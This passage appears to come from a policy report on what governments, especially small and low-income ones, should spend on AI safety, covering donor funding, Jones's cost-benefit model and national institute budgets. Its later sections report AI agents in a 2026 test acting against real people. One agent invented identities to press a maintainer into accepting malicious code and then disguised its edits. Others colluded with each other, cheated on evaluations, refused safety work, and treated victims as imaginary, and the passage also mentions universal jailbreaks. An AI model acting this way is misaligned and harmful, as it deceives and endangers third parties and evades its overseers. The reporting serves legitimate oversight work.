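So far, foreign governments and foundations have paid for much of the safety work in Africa. Canada's development research agency and the British foreign ministry fund the Cape Town hub through a programme that supports twelve AI laboratories at African universities (IDRC, *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*). Sweden was an earlier partner. Much larger sums go to adoption. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi (2026) announced an initial €50 million for African AI start-ups, and AWS and Microsoft have given credits for their computing services.

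Critics object that donors' money brings donors' priorities, and several arrangements give them reason to worry. Kenya's national AI strategy lists German, EU, Canadian and British bodies as partners in its development, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. The Global Center on AI Governance names Google as its partner in training African data protection authorities, which may one day have to investigate Google. The African Union Commission signed an agreement with Google on AI and cloud infrastructure in February 2026 (African Union, 2026). If the Union later negotiates with technology companies for all its members, as Segun and colleagues want, it will be negotiating with a company that already helps it.

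None of this shows that a donor changed anyone's conclusions. Britain helps pay for the Cape Town hub, yet Shock has criticised the emphasis on existential risks that Britain did much to promote, which is some evidence to the contrary. Donors probably have more influence over which projects exist. A researcher who can get money to evaluate the uses of AI that Google favours, but not to study how AI affects Kenyan call centres, will tend to do the evaluation.

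A common fund with many contributors would reduce any single donor's influence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* mentions a UN Secretary-General's report on ways to finance AI capacity-building, but the options in that report are voluntary, so such a fund might struggle to raise money, as the smallpox campaign did.

### What a low-income country could afford

The costs below are rough estimates for a low-income country that has no AI safety staff today. They assume that a nurse there costs the government $5,000 a year.

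The cheapest option is five trained officials and a contact point for AI incidents. At $20,000 each, the officials would cost $100,000 a year, with another $50,000 for travel, equipment and access to AI models. The Cape Town fellowship costs about $20,500 per person, so training all five there would add a one-off cost of about $100,000. Training might cost less, because stipends make up 46% of the fellowship's price and officials could keep their salaries instead. The officials could work in the team that already handles cyberattacks, if the country has one.

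The next option adds a share in a regional institute. Canada's published grants give a lower limit for what an institute would cost. Over four years, IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)* receives C$1,977,900 and its *African Growth and AI Network* receives C$1,697,000, which is between C$400,000 and C$500,000 a year each. These projects study policy and the economy. An institute that tested models would need more specialists and computing power. It would cost $4 million a year with thirty staff at $80,000 each, $1 million for computing and $600,000 for everything else. Ten countries could share that for $400,000 each.

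A country that set up a full national institute would pay the whole $4 million itself, which would still be low by international standards. Canada's C$50 million would come to about US$7 million a year if spread over five years, and Britain started with £100 million.

| Option | Estimated cost per year | Nurses the same money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Five officials and a contact point | $150,000, plus about $100,000 once for training | 30 |
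| The same, with a tenth share in a regional institute | $550,000 | 110 |
| A full national institute | $4 million | 800 |

The cheapest option is easy to justify for almost any country that buys AI systems. In Australia, OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the officials who needed it, and a contact point that developers knew about might have saved most of that time. A unit of five officials could also read foreign evaluations and stop a ministry from buying a bad product, and avoiding one such mistake could save enough money to pay for the unit.

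A regional institute is good value only if the other members keep paying. If three of the ten stopped, each remaining member would owe about $570,000 instead of $400,000, and some of them might then leave too. Members could set contributions by national income, which would make the institute cheaper for the poorest countries but more dependent on one or two large ones. The five officials would still be needed, because somebody in each government has to ask the institute useful questions and act on the answers.

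A full AI safety institute is hard to defend for a low-income country at present. It would cost $4 million a year, as much as employing 800 nurses, and foreign companies could still refuse it access to their newest models. A donor might pay, but grants of this kind usually last about four years. When the grant ended, the government would have to cover the cost itself or dismiss the specialists it had trained, who could probably earn more abroad.

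## How much safety spending is worth it to one country

A government has to pay for AI safety work without knowing whether the disaster it fears would ever have happened. Economists face the same problem with flood defences and road safety, and they usually compare the cost with the value of the lives they expect it to save. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this method to the chance that AI kills everyone. In most of the cases Jones considers, the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its GDP on the problem every year.

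That would be more than $310 billion a year, and Jones reaches this figure without counting future generations. But he treats the United States as a single decision-maker protecting its own people. A smaller country that did the same calculation would get a very different answer.

### The value of a life

To decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, regulators use the "value of a statistical life", which comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a danger that would kill one of them, the value is $10 million, roughly what American agencies use.

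If a life is valued at $10 million, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year of American GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. Jones spreads the payment over two decades and gets about 5% of GDP a year. This is a ceiling, because it assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. He admits that nobody knows whether this was the right amount, but the response suggests that people will accept large losses to avoid a risk smaller than the one many experts see in AI.

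Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending to reduce catastrophic risks. A finance ministry can therefore take the argument seriously without accepting longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most.

### Jones's model

In the model, a country has income y. It spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, choosing x to make this sum as large as possible:

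u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

The first term is the wellbeing that people get from consumption now. V is the wellbeing they can expect from the rest of their lives, β discounts it because it comes later, and δ(x) is the probability that they don't live to enjoy it. More spending lowers the first term and raises the second. The risk falls with spending like this:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−αNx)

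- δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. Jones's baseline is 1%, as a one-off risk at the end of ten years.
- φ is the share of the risk that spending could ever remove. The baseline is half, so even unlimited spending would leave a risk of 0.5%.
- αN measures how well the money works, where N is the number of people contributing. Jones assumes that spending one whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Since the spending goes on for ten years, αN is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9.

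The exponential means that each further dollar removes less risk than the one before.

Jones then has to put V into money. A typical American is about 40, with 40 years left to live and a life valued at $10 million. Ten years later only 30 years remain, so he uses $7.5 million. After discounting at 1% a year, that is about 120 times what an average American consumes in a year. Removing all of the removable risk is therefore worth 0.5% × 120 = 0.6, or 60% of one year's GDP. (The model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing.)

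The best amount is the one at which the last dollar brings exactly as much benefit as it costs. With income set to 1, this happens when

exp(6.9x) = 6.9 × 0.6 × (1 − x)²

The squared term comes from Jones's assumption that people miss each dollar more as they have fewer left. Both sides equal about 3 when x is 0.158, so the optimum is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. That would leave a risk of 0.67%. Jones also changes one assumption at a time:

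| Change to the baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| A risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

A country should spend nothing if even the first dollar, which removes the most risk, brings less than a dollar of benefit. This happens when αN × φδ₀ × βV/u′(y) is below 1, where u′(y) converts wellbeing into money. At the baseline this ratio is 10 × ln 2 × 0.6, or about 4.2. (Jones gives 3 because he uses a rougher approximation.) If the risk were 0.1%, the ratio would be 0.42 and the country should spend nothing.

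Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random ones. He varied the risk from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the number of years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with an optimum of zero fell to 13%.

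Jones presented the same results in July 2025, and his chapter published later that year keeps the conclusion that at least 1% is justified in most cases. In January 2026 he repeated the simulation results in an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) and said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Counting the cost for all ten years

The 15.8% figure fails a simple check. Spending that share of GDP every year for ten years would cost Americans 158% of one year's GDP. It would remove two-thirds of the removable risk, which is worth 40% of a year's GDP, because removing all of it is worth only 60%.

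The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones assumes that ten years of spending reduce the risk, which is why 10 appears in 10 × ln 2. But he compares the value of life, measured in years of consumption, with the cost of only one year of spending. If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar at the baseline returns about 42 cents instead of $4.20, and the best amount to spend is zero.

This correction, which is not in Jones's paper or the published comments on it, greatly changes the headline numbers but weakens the general argument less. Jones assumed a cautious 1% risk, but he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. With the cost counted in full and everything else at the baseline, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. The optimum is 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8%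 at a 10% risk.

More effective spending would also raise the return. Jones's baseline assumes that removing half of the removable risk would cost a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion. If the same money removed 99% of the removable risk, the first dollar would return about $2.80 even at a risk of 1%. So a large programme can still make sense for the United States, but only if the risk is well above 1% or spending is much more effective than Jones assumes.

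### The sum for a smaller country

Jones does not say who would do the spending. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on his paper, Chevalier (2025) suggests that the natural reading is that each national government would spend on behalf of its own citizens. She points out that a nation could not keep the benefits to itself, because preventing human extinction protects everyone.

The following calculation, which is not Jones's, extends the model to other countries. Suppose a country with an economy k times the size of America's acts alone, faces the same risk, and values its people's lives at the same multiple of their consumption. A dollar buys the same reduction in risk whichever government spends it, but this government counts only the benefit to its own people, which is k times the American benefit. The first dollar therefore returns 4.2 × k in Jones's version, and 0.42 × k when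 the cost is counted for all ten years.

| Who pays and benefits | Size (US = 1) | Return on the first dollar, Jones's version | Return with ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries together | about 3.8 | $16 | $1.60 |
| United States | 1 | $4.20 | $0.42 |
| An economy a quarter as large | 0.25 | $1.05 | $0.11 |
| An economy a tenth as large | 0.1 | $0.42 | $0.04 |
| An economy 1% as large | 0.01 | $0.04 | $0.004 |

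Even on Jones's generous version, a dollar of spending returns less than a dollar to any country whose economy is smaller than about a quarter of America's, or roughly $7.4 trillion. Apart from the United States, only China and the EU, if it acts as a bloc, are above that threshold, while Germany, Japan and Britain are all below it. A country with 1% of American GDP, about the size of Finland's economy, gets back four cents per dollar.

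This is a free-rider problem, because the spending may be well worth it to the world but almost all of the benefit goes to people in other countries. The return shrinks further if someone else spends first. If the United States had already removed two-thirds of the removable risk, the Finland-sized country would get back little more than a cent.

Countries can make the spending worthwhile by acting jointly. If a hundred such countries agreed that each would pay only if the others did, every dollar from one of them would bring 99 more, and each would get the same return as the United States. Once the full cost is counted, that return still wouldn't justify the spending at a 1% risk, but the return from an agreement among all countries would. The best joint contribution would be about 1.7% of world GDP a year. A country of Finland's size would owe around $5 billion a year. If it stayed out,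 it would save all of that and lose less than half a cent's worth of its own protection for each dollar saved. Advocates of pooling therefore want the contributions to be binding.

Spending on asteroid defence suggests that governments do behave this way. Chevalier compares the two risks because a large asteroid could also kill everyone, and no country can keep the benefits of deflecting one to itself. She estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence between 2015 and 2024. Her generous estimate for Europe is that it now spends about half as much per person, and she writes that other countries "are not spending meaningfully at all".

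The calculation leaves out local benefits, which are nearly all of what a small country gains from safety spending. When the country's own officials stop a ministry from buying a faulty AI system, for example, the country keeps the whole saving. It also keeps most of the benefit of handling AI accidents well, and Jackson describes plausible accidents that would cost from millions to billions of dollars.

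If L is the local benefit from each dollar, the full return in Jones's version is 4.2k + L. The Finland-sized country needs L to be at least 96 cents to break even. It should therefore judge a safety programme almost entirely by its local benefits, and treat any effect on extinction risk as a small bonus.

### A break-even study from RAND

Jones needs a figure for the risk before he can say how much to spend. Break-even analysis instead starts with a given cost and calculates how much good the money would have to do to justify it. Regulators use it when they can't agree on a probability but may be able to agree on whether that probability is above or below some threshold.

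In March 2026, RAND published a study about a large American programme of research into making AI trustworthy, safe and secure. According to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks, the study examines whether "a major national investment" could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

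Suppose such a programme cost $10 billion. It would break even if it saved 1,000 American lives, at Jones's value of $10 million each, or prevented ten accidents that would each have cost $1 billion. If its only effect were to reduce the chance that AI kills all 340 million Americans, it would have to cut that chance by about 1 in 340,000 to break even. These are rough calculations, and neither they nor the assumed cost are RAND's.

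At Jones's baseline, $10 billion would cut the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 in 900,000. To be worth it for that reduction alone, the first $10 billion would have to work nearly three times as well as he assumes. It might, because a neglected field probably has some cheap, useful projects that nobody has funded, and Jones's formula makes no special allowance for them. The programme would also prevent some ordinary accidents, and with those included it looks like a reasonable bet for the United States.

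The programme would be a worse investment for a country of five million people. At the same value per life, it would have to cut the risk by 1 in 5,000 to justify that country paying for it alone. Break-even results for one country, such as those from Jones's model, don't automatically apply to another.

### Guesses about the risk

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction from past cases, so Jones relies on experts' opinions. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York speaking for himself, questioned these opinions at a conference in July 2025. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he noted that survey answers depend on how the questions are framed and that people handle extreme probabilities badly. He also quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who thought many of the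 questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

This is a fair objection to any precise optimum, but it is less of a reason to spend nothing, because the true risk could be higher than the guess as well as lower. Lashkari mentioned that a cautious government might plan for the highest risk it considers plausible, which would push spending up.

The value of a life is uncertain too. Adding up 340 million individual lives may not capture how people feel about extinction, and Chevalier's asteroid figures suggest that governments act as if extinction mattered less than that sum. She generously puts the American cost at $3 billion and guesses that the spending halved the danger, cutting the ten-year chance of losing the American population by 0.0012 percentage points. That is equivalent to saving about 4,000 lives at $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones uses.

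With the lower figure, every return in the table above would fall by nine-tenths. But low spending doesn't prove that Americans want it low. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% gave asteroid defence top priority among NASA's tasks and only 9% opposed it. She thinks voters may find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely event. Spending on AI safety would be even harder for them to judge, since astronomers can at least track an asteroid.

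### Unknown returns to spending

The weakest part of the model is the link between spending and safety, for which Jones acknowledges he has no data. In March 2025, his example used a risk of 1% and assumed that spending 1% more would reduce it by 0.01% of its level. By July, he was using a risk of 0.1% and an effect ten times larger. Both versions give the same answer, 1.8% of GDP, so readers cannot tell from the answer alone that the assumptions changed.

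Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, doubts that money could buy much safety. He argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is worth too much. Lashkari raised the related problem that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast companies develop AI, which makes it hard to treat safety spending as a separate item in a budget.

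If Gans is right, φ is close to zero for research grants, and safety mainly requires people to give up growth and medical progress. That loss could be very large. In earlier work, Jones found that even cautious people might accept a 25% chance of extinction if AI would otherwise halve death rates. But Gans overstates his case, because better safeguards against misuse and better-defended hospitals reduce some risks without slowing progress, even if they would do little against a superintelligence.

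A newer model produces far larger reductions in risk than any in Jones's baseline. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller.

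But they too follow from the model's assumptions about safety research, so they are not independent evidence that the research works. The computing power also belongs to frontier developers, whom the American government could perhaps order to reallocate it. The Finnish or Kenyan government could not, and would have to buy computing power at market prices for researchers who may not have access to the newest models.

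### How fast the field could absorb money

Even if safety research works, a small field cannot usefully spend $310 billion, or one per cent of American GDP, next year. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts all American federal spending on non-military AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 financial year, and private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. Spending $310 billion on safety would be over 90 times the first figure and nearly three times the second.

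If the government started from that $3.3 billion and doubled it every year, it would need between six and seven years to reach 1% of GDP, which is most of the decade in Jones's baseline. Doubling every year is also hard to sustain. In 2021 a national commission recommended it for federal AI research, with a target of $16 billion by 2025, and the government reached about a fifth of that. A lack of political will was probably a bigger obstacle there than a shortage of good projects, but a safety programme would need both political will and good projects.

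Existing costed requests are much smaller. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the American AI safety institute needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, compared with a budget of $15 million. Jones's 1% would pay for about 3,700 institutes at $84 million each. IFP's estimate covers only one agency's present tasks, so it doesn't indicate how much the whole field could use, but it does show how far the spending in economists' models exceeds anything officials have planned.

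A shortage of qualified people usually limits what extra spending can achieve. Suppose a field has 1,000 qualified researchers and a government doubles the field's budget. If nobody new can join for two years, employers will compete for the same 1,000 people, and most of the new money will go into higher salaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports more than 3,700 applications for a fellowship in AI safety policy. That suggests people would take up funded training, though many applicants may not be qualified, and policy work requires different skills from testing models.

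ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, is more optimistic about public funding. It cites the National Institutes of Health, whose grants led to more biotechnology patents without displacing private investment. But biomedical research already had thousands of laboratories and a steady supply of graduates, so the comparison will fit AI safety better in ten years than it does now.

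Gan's model measures safety research in computing power, which a government can buy faster than it can train scientists. If AI systems can do much of the research, a rich country could usefully spend more money quickly. Somebody would still have to check the results, and a mistake in safety research done by AI could be hard to notice.

All this favours starting at a scale the field can manage and increasing the budget as people finish their training. The world's total supply of researchers matters less to small countries than to large ones. A government that wants five trained officials is limited mainly by how many suitable people it can find and keep.

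### Data that would narrow the range

Jones ended his July 2025 talk with open questions about how large the risk is, how much governments and companies now spend on reducing it, and what evidence there is that the spending works. Working out current spending is mostly accounting. The size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending are harder to estimate, and they affect the answer more than the value placed on a life does. Plausible figures for that value run from $750,000 to $15 million, a twentyfold range, while estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more and the effectiveness of spending has barely been measured.

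In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes a way to better estimate the losses. The American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he suggests it do the same for the most severe AI risks. If several insurers independently priced the same scenario, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, governments would get a range of costs and could see where the insurers disagreed. The exercise would provide more information about the cost of a disaster than about its likelihood, but a break-even study needs that kind of cost estimate.

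The effectiveness of safety spending is easier to study than extinction, because researchers can measure smaller things that probably contribute to effectiveness. A funder could give several teams the same budget and model, and record how much each team reduced the model's success at dangerous tasks. Repeating this with larger budgets would show how quickly the returns fall. For now, the exponential in Jones's formula is an assumption about that rate. Funders could also publish how many good applications they turn down for lack of money. A high number would mean that the field could absorb more funding, while a low number would mean that training researchers should come first.

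The most useful number for a small country is L, which almost entirely determines how much safety spending is worth it to an economy of that size. The government would have its own estimate of L within a few years if each ministry recorded what AI failures and AI-assisted attacks had cost it.

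## What governments spend and what their institutes have achieved

The United States government gives its AI testing centre about $10 million a year. The 1% of GDP in Jones's paper would be some 30,000 times as much. Britain's institute has about eight times the American budget, but 1% of British GDP would still be 500 times that. With budgets this small, a finance ministry can learn more from what the existing institutes have done with their money than from further estimates of the ideal amount.

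### Current budgets

The table covers government funding for testing AI systems or studying their risks. The last column shows roughly what share of the national economy each year's funding represents.

| Recipient | Public money | Period | Yearly spending per million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million, before a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | Probably four years | £20 |
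| US centre | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | $0.30 |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million | Assumed to be five years | C$3 |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million | Assumed to be four years | A$3 |
| India's Safe & Trusted AI section | 204.6 million rupees | Five years | 0.1 rupees |

Relative to GDP, Britain spends about sixty times as much as the United States. The British figure is 0.002%, or £20 per £1 million of GDP, and the American figure is 0.00003%.

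According to Out-Law News, Rachel Reeves pledged the £240 million as chancellor in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets several years ahead. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of Britain's. That implies roughly £60 million a year for Britain, which is consistent with £240 million over four years.

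Spending by other members of the Network is harder to compare. Japan's institute is part of a public agency for information technology, South Korea's is part of a state research institute, and Singapore's is a university centre. France's draws on several existing bodies. The hosts' budgets cover much other work, so they don't show how much is spent on AI safety. The EU's AI Office also enforces the AI Act, so its budget pays for lawyers as well as testers.

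Staff figures are even scarcer. The British institute, AISI, says it has over 100 technical staff, compared with just over 30 researchers in May 2024. The Associated Press calls the American centre "tiny" and reports that people have left it, but gives no headcount.

British funding has grown quickly. Britain's institute had an initial £100 million when Araujo and colleagues described the first institutes in October 2024, and ministers have since promised £360 million more. The American centre's budget has stayed small. IFP estimated that the centre needs at least $84 million a year and assumed it had $15 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026.

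Companies spend far more on AI than governments spend on checking it. Private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, by CSIS's count, and has risen a great deal since. At the 2024 rate, investment matched the British institute's yearly budget every six and a half hours and the American centre's every 48 minutes. A tester doesn't need a developer's budget, since running a model costs far less than building it. But testers and developers compete for the same specialists, and a government with $10 million cannot outbid companies for many of them. It would be fairer to compare government budgets with what companies spend on safety, but Jones listed that figure among the things nobody has worked out.

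### The British package of October 2026

Four days before his first autumn Budget, the British chancellor, John Healey, announced a large package of spending on AI. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put it at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms together. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, used a lower total, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the listed items and got £621 million. Of this, £415 million was for security, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) breaks down as follows:

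| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Surveillance of disease and medical countermeasures |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
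| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents for cyber defence |

Only the first item, 19% of the listed money, is mainly about whether AI systems themselves are safe. Treating the £700 million headline figure as a safety budget would overstate safety spending nearly sixfold. The cyber and biosecurity items are close to the defences Leicht recommends to middle powers.

The rest of the package is largely industrial policy. It includes £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies and money for chip design in Edinburgh and an AI centre in Manchester. The government also set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. This research is useful but falls outside the definition of safety used here.

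OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At face value, this is more than the new money for the institute that tests the same companies. The credits don't go to the institute and probably cost the companies much less than £200 million, so they don't show that anyone has bought a favourable test. But they give the government another reason to stay on good terms with two companies it is supposed to check. They are also in tension with the AI minister's remark in the same announcement that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

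HM Treasury doesn't say how many years the institute's extra £120 million covers. If it covers three, the institute's yearly budget will rise from about £60 million to £100 million. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the £120 million is worth $161 million, or sixteen years of the American centre's present budget.

British funding has lasted so far. A Conservative government founded the institute, and two Labour chancellors have since added to its funding. But politicians have shifted its focus from safety in general towards security. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), describes the result as a "clearer, more focused remit". Funding promised for several years is also worth more to an institute than the same sum voted annually, because a scientist who could earn far more at a company will at least want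 to know that the job will still exist next year.

### The American centre

The American institute opened as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

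CAISI has changed directors repeatedly, as well as changing its name. In April 2026 the administration appointed a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, NIST, has since also been its acting director.

Congress has been more supportive than this turnover suggests. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would give the centre a legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. (Congress would still have to approve the actual funding each year.) The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" for the centre's duties. He proposed $100 million and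 then withdrew the proposal, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and then withdrew a change to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire.

The centre has meanwhile stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Control of it has also moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. About six months earlier, according to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. Two former government officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

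Critics fear that politicians will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The silence began before the reported transfer, so the transfer can't have caused it, though two White House officials had apparently been involved for months by then. Tests that the centre keeps to itself may still help American officials, but they don't help a ministry in another country that had planned to rely on American evaluations.

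The centre's history supports the worry about depending on a foreign institute, but it also suggests that founding a domestic one doesn't guarantee independent advice. A new government can change an institute's purpose while keeping its staff and building. A law requiring the centre to publish its results, with exceptions for secrets, would have made it harder to keep them unpublished, as they are now.

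### British tests of AI models

The British institute, AISI, had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, according to Beaumont. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, brought together two years of results and found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Models succeeded at roughly apprentice-level cyber security tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's summary of the findings.

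In July 2026 AISI reported that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A government without access to closed models can use this gap to estimate roughly how long its country has to prepare before criminals can run something similar without any company watching.

The institute also tested how models behave. When four frontier models worked as coding assistants on safety research, it found no confirmed case of sabotage, though two of them often refused to do the work. It found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes some of its results less reliable, since a model that finds a way round a task may get credit for solving it. It also found that models can do more when testers allow them more computing time, so a test with a low limit may make a dangerous model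 look safe.

The institute's influence on developers is harder to establish than its output. Beaumont reports that tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards on almost any forbidden question. He writes that the institute helped to fix critical weaknesses. This is plausible, because the companies invited the tests and had good reason to fix what they found. But Beaumont is the institute's own director, and he doesn't say which repair addressed each weakness. He also reports that an exercise with the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That figure depends heavily on what counts as a separate vulnerability, since a single weakness can let through thousands of differently worded attacks.

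The institute has measured a rise in the effort an attack takes, which is some independent sign of progress. Its testers could once find a universal jailbreak within minutes, but several model generations later they needed several hours. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The companies were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons, so the institute can take credit for only part of the gain. In February 2026 the institute published an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so even the better safeguards may not hold for long.

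The institute's list of its work includes no case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of a test, though developers may have done so privately. On the public evidence, the institute has helped companies fix particular weaknesses and has told governments a good deal about how fast the risks are growing, which is roughly what a body without legal powers could hope to do.

### The July 2026 cyber test

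In July 2026, one of the institute's tests reached people outside it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes testing seven models on two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent must find a protected piece of data. To see the most the models could do, the testers gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

The institute ran the challenge 122 times. In ten of them, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 runs and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 runs.

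In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In another incident, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

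The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The institute noticed on the morning of the 28th, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but some of the behaviour had gone unnoticed for up to three days. The institute found no resulting harm in the real world.

The test was partly at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The institute also admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access, which it had judged acceptable for weaker models. These mistakes are only a partial explanation, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to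 solve the task properly.

To find out why, the institute repeated the situation in simulations, which it describes in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

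This is probably the institute's most important result so far. Without it, a developer could dismiss bad behaviour in a test by pointing out that the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still count such behaviour as evidence of a failure, because a model that convinces itself that its victims are imaginary could do so outside a test too. The investigation also gave the institute a new behaviour to look for, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

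The numbers don't measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use, because there were few runs and the testers had switched off filters that the public versions of these models have. AISI (2026) still considers the incident relevant to anyone who lets AI agents do long tasks without supervision.

The test also put strangers at risk without their knowledge, and the institute concedes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A maintainer in a hurry might have accepted the code. The institute now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's parallel investigation, confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. The institute also plans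 an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The incident is a warning about scale for any country thinking of founding an institute. Britain's institute had over 100 technical staff and a security team that reacted within minutes, and it still missed the behaviour for days. A team of ten with the same models and no security staff might have learned of the attack from GitHub. Such a team would do better to start with tests that don't give an agent internet access, such as asking a model questions in the national language, and to leave attack simulations to institutes that can contain them.

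### Research grants and free tools

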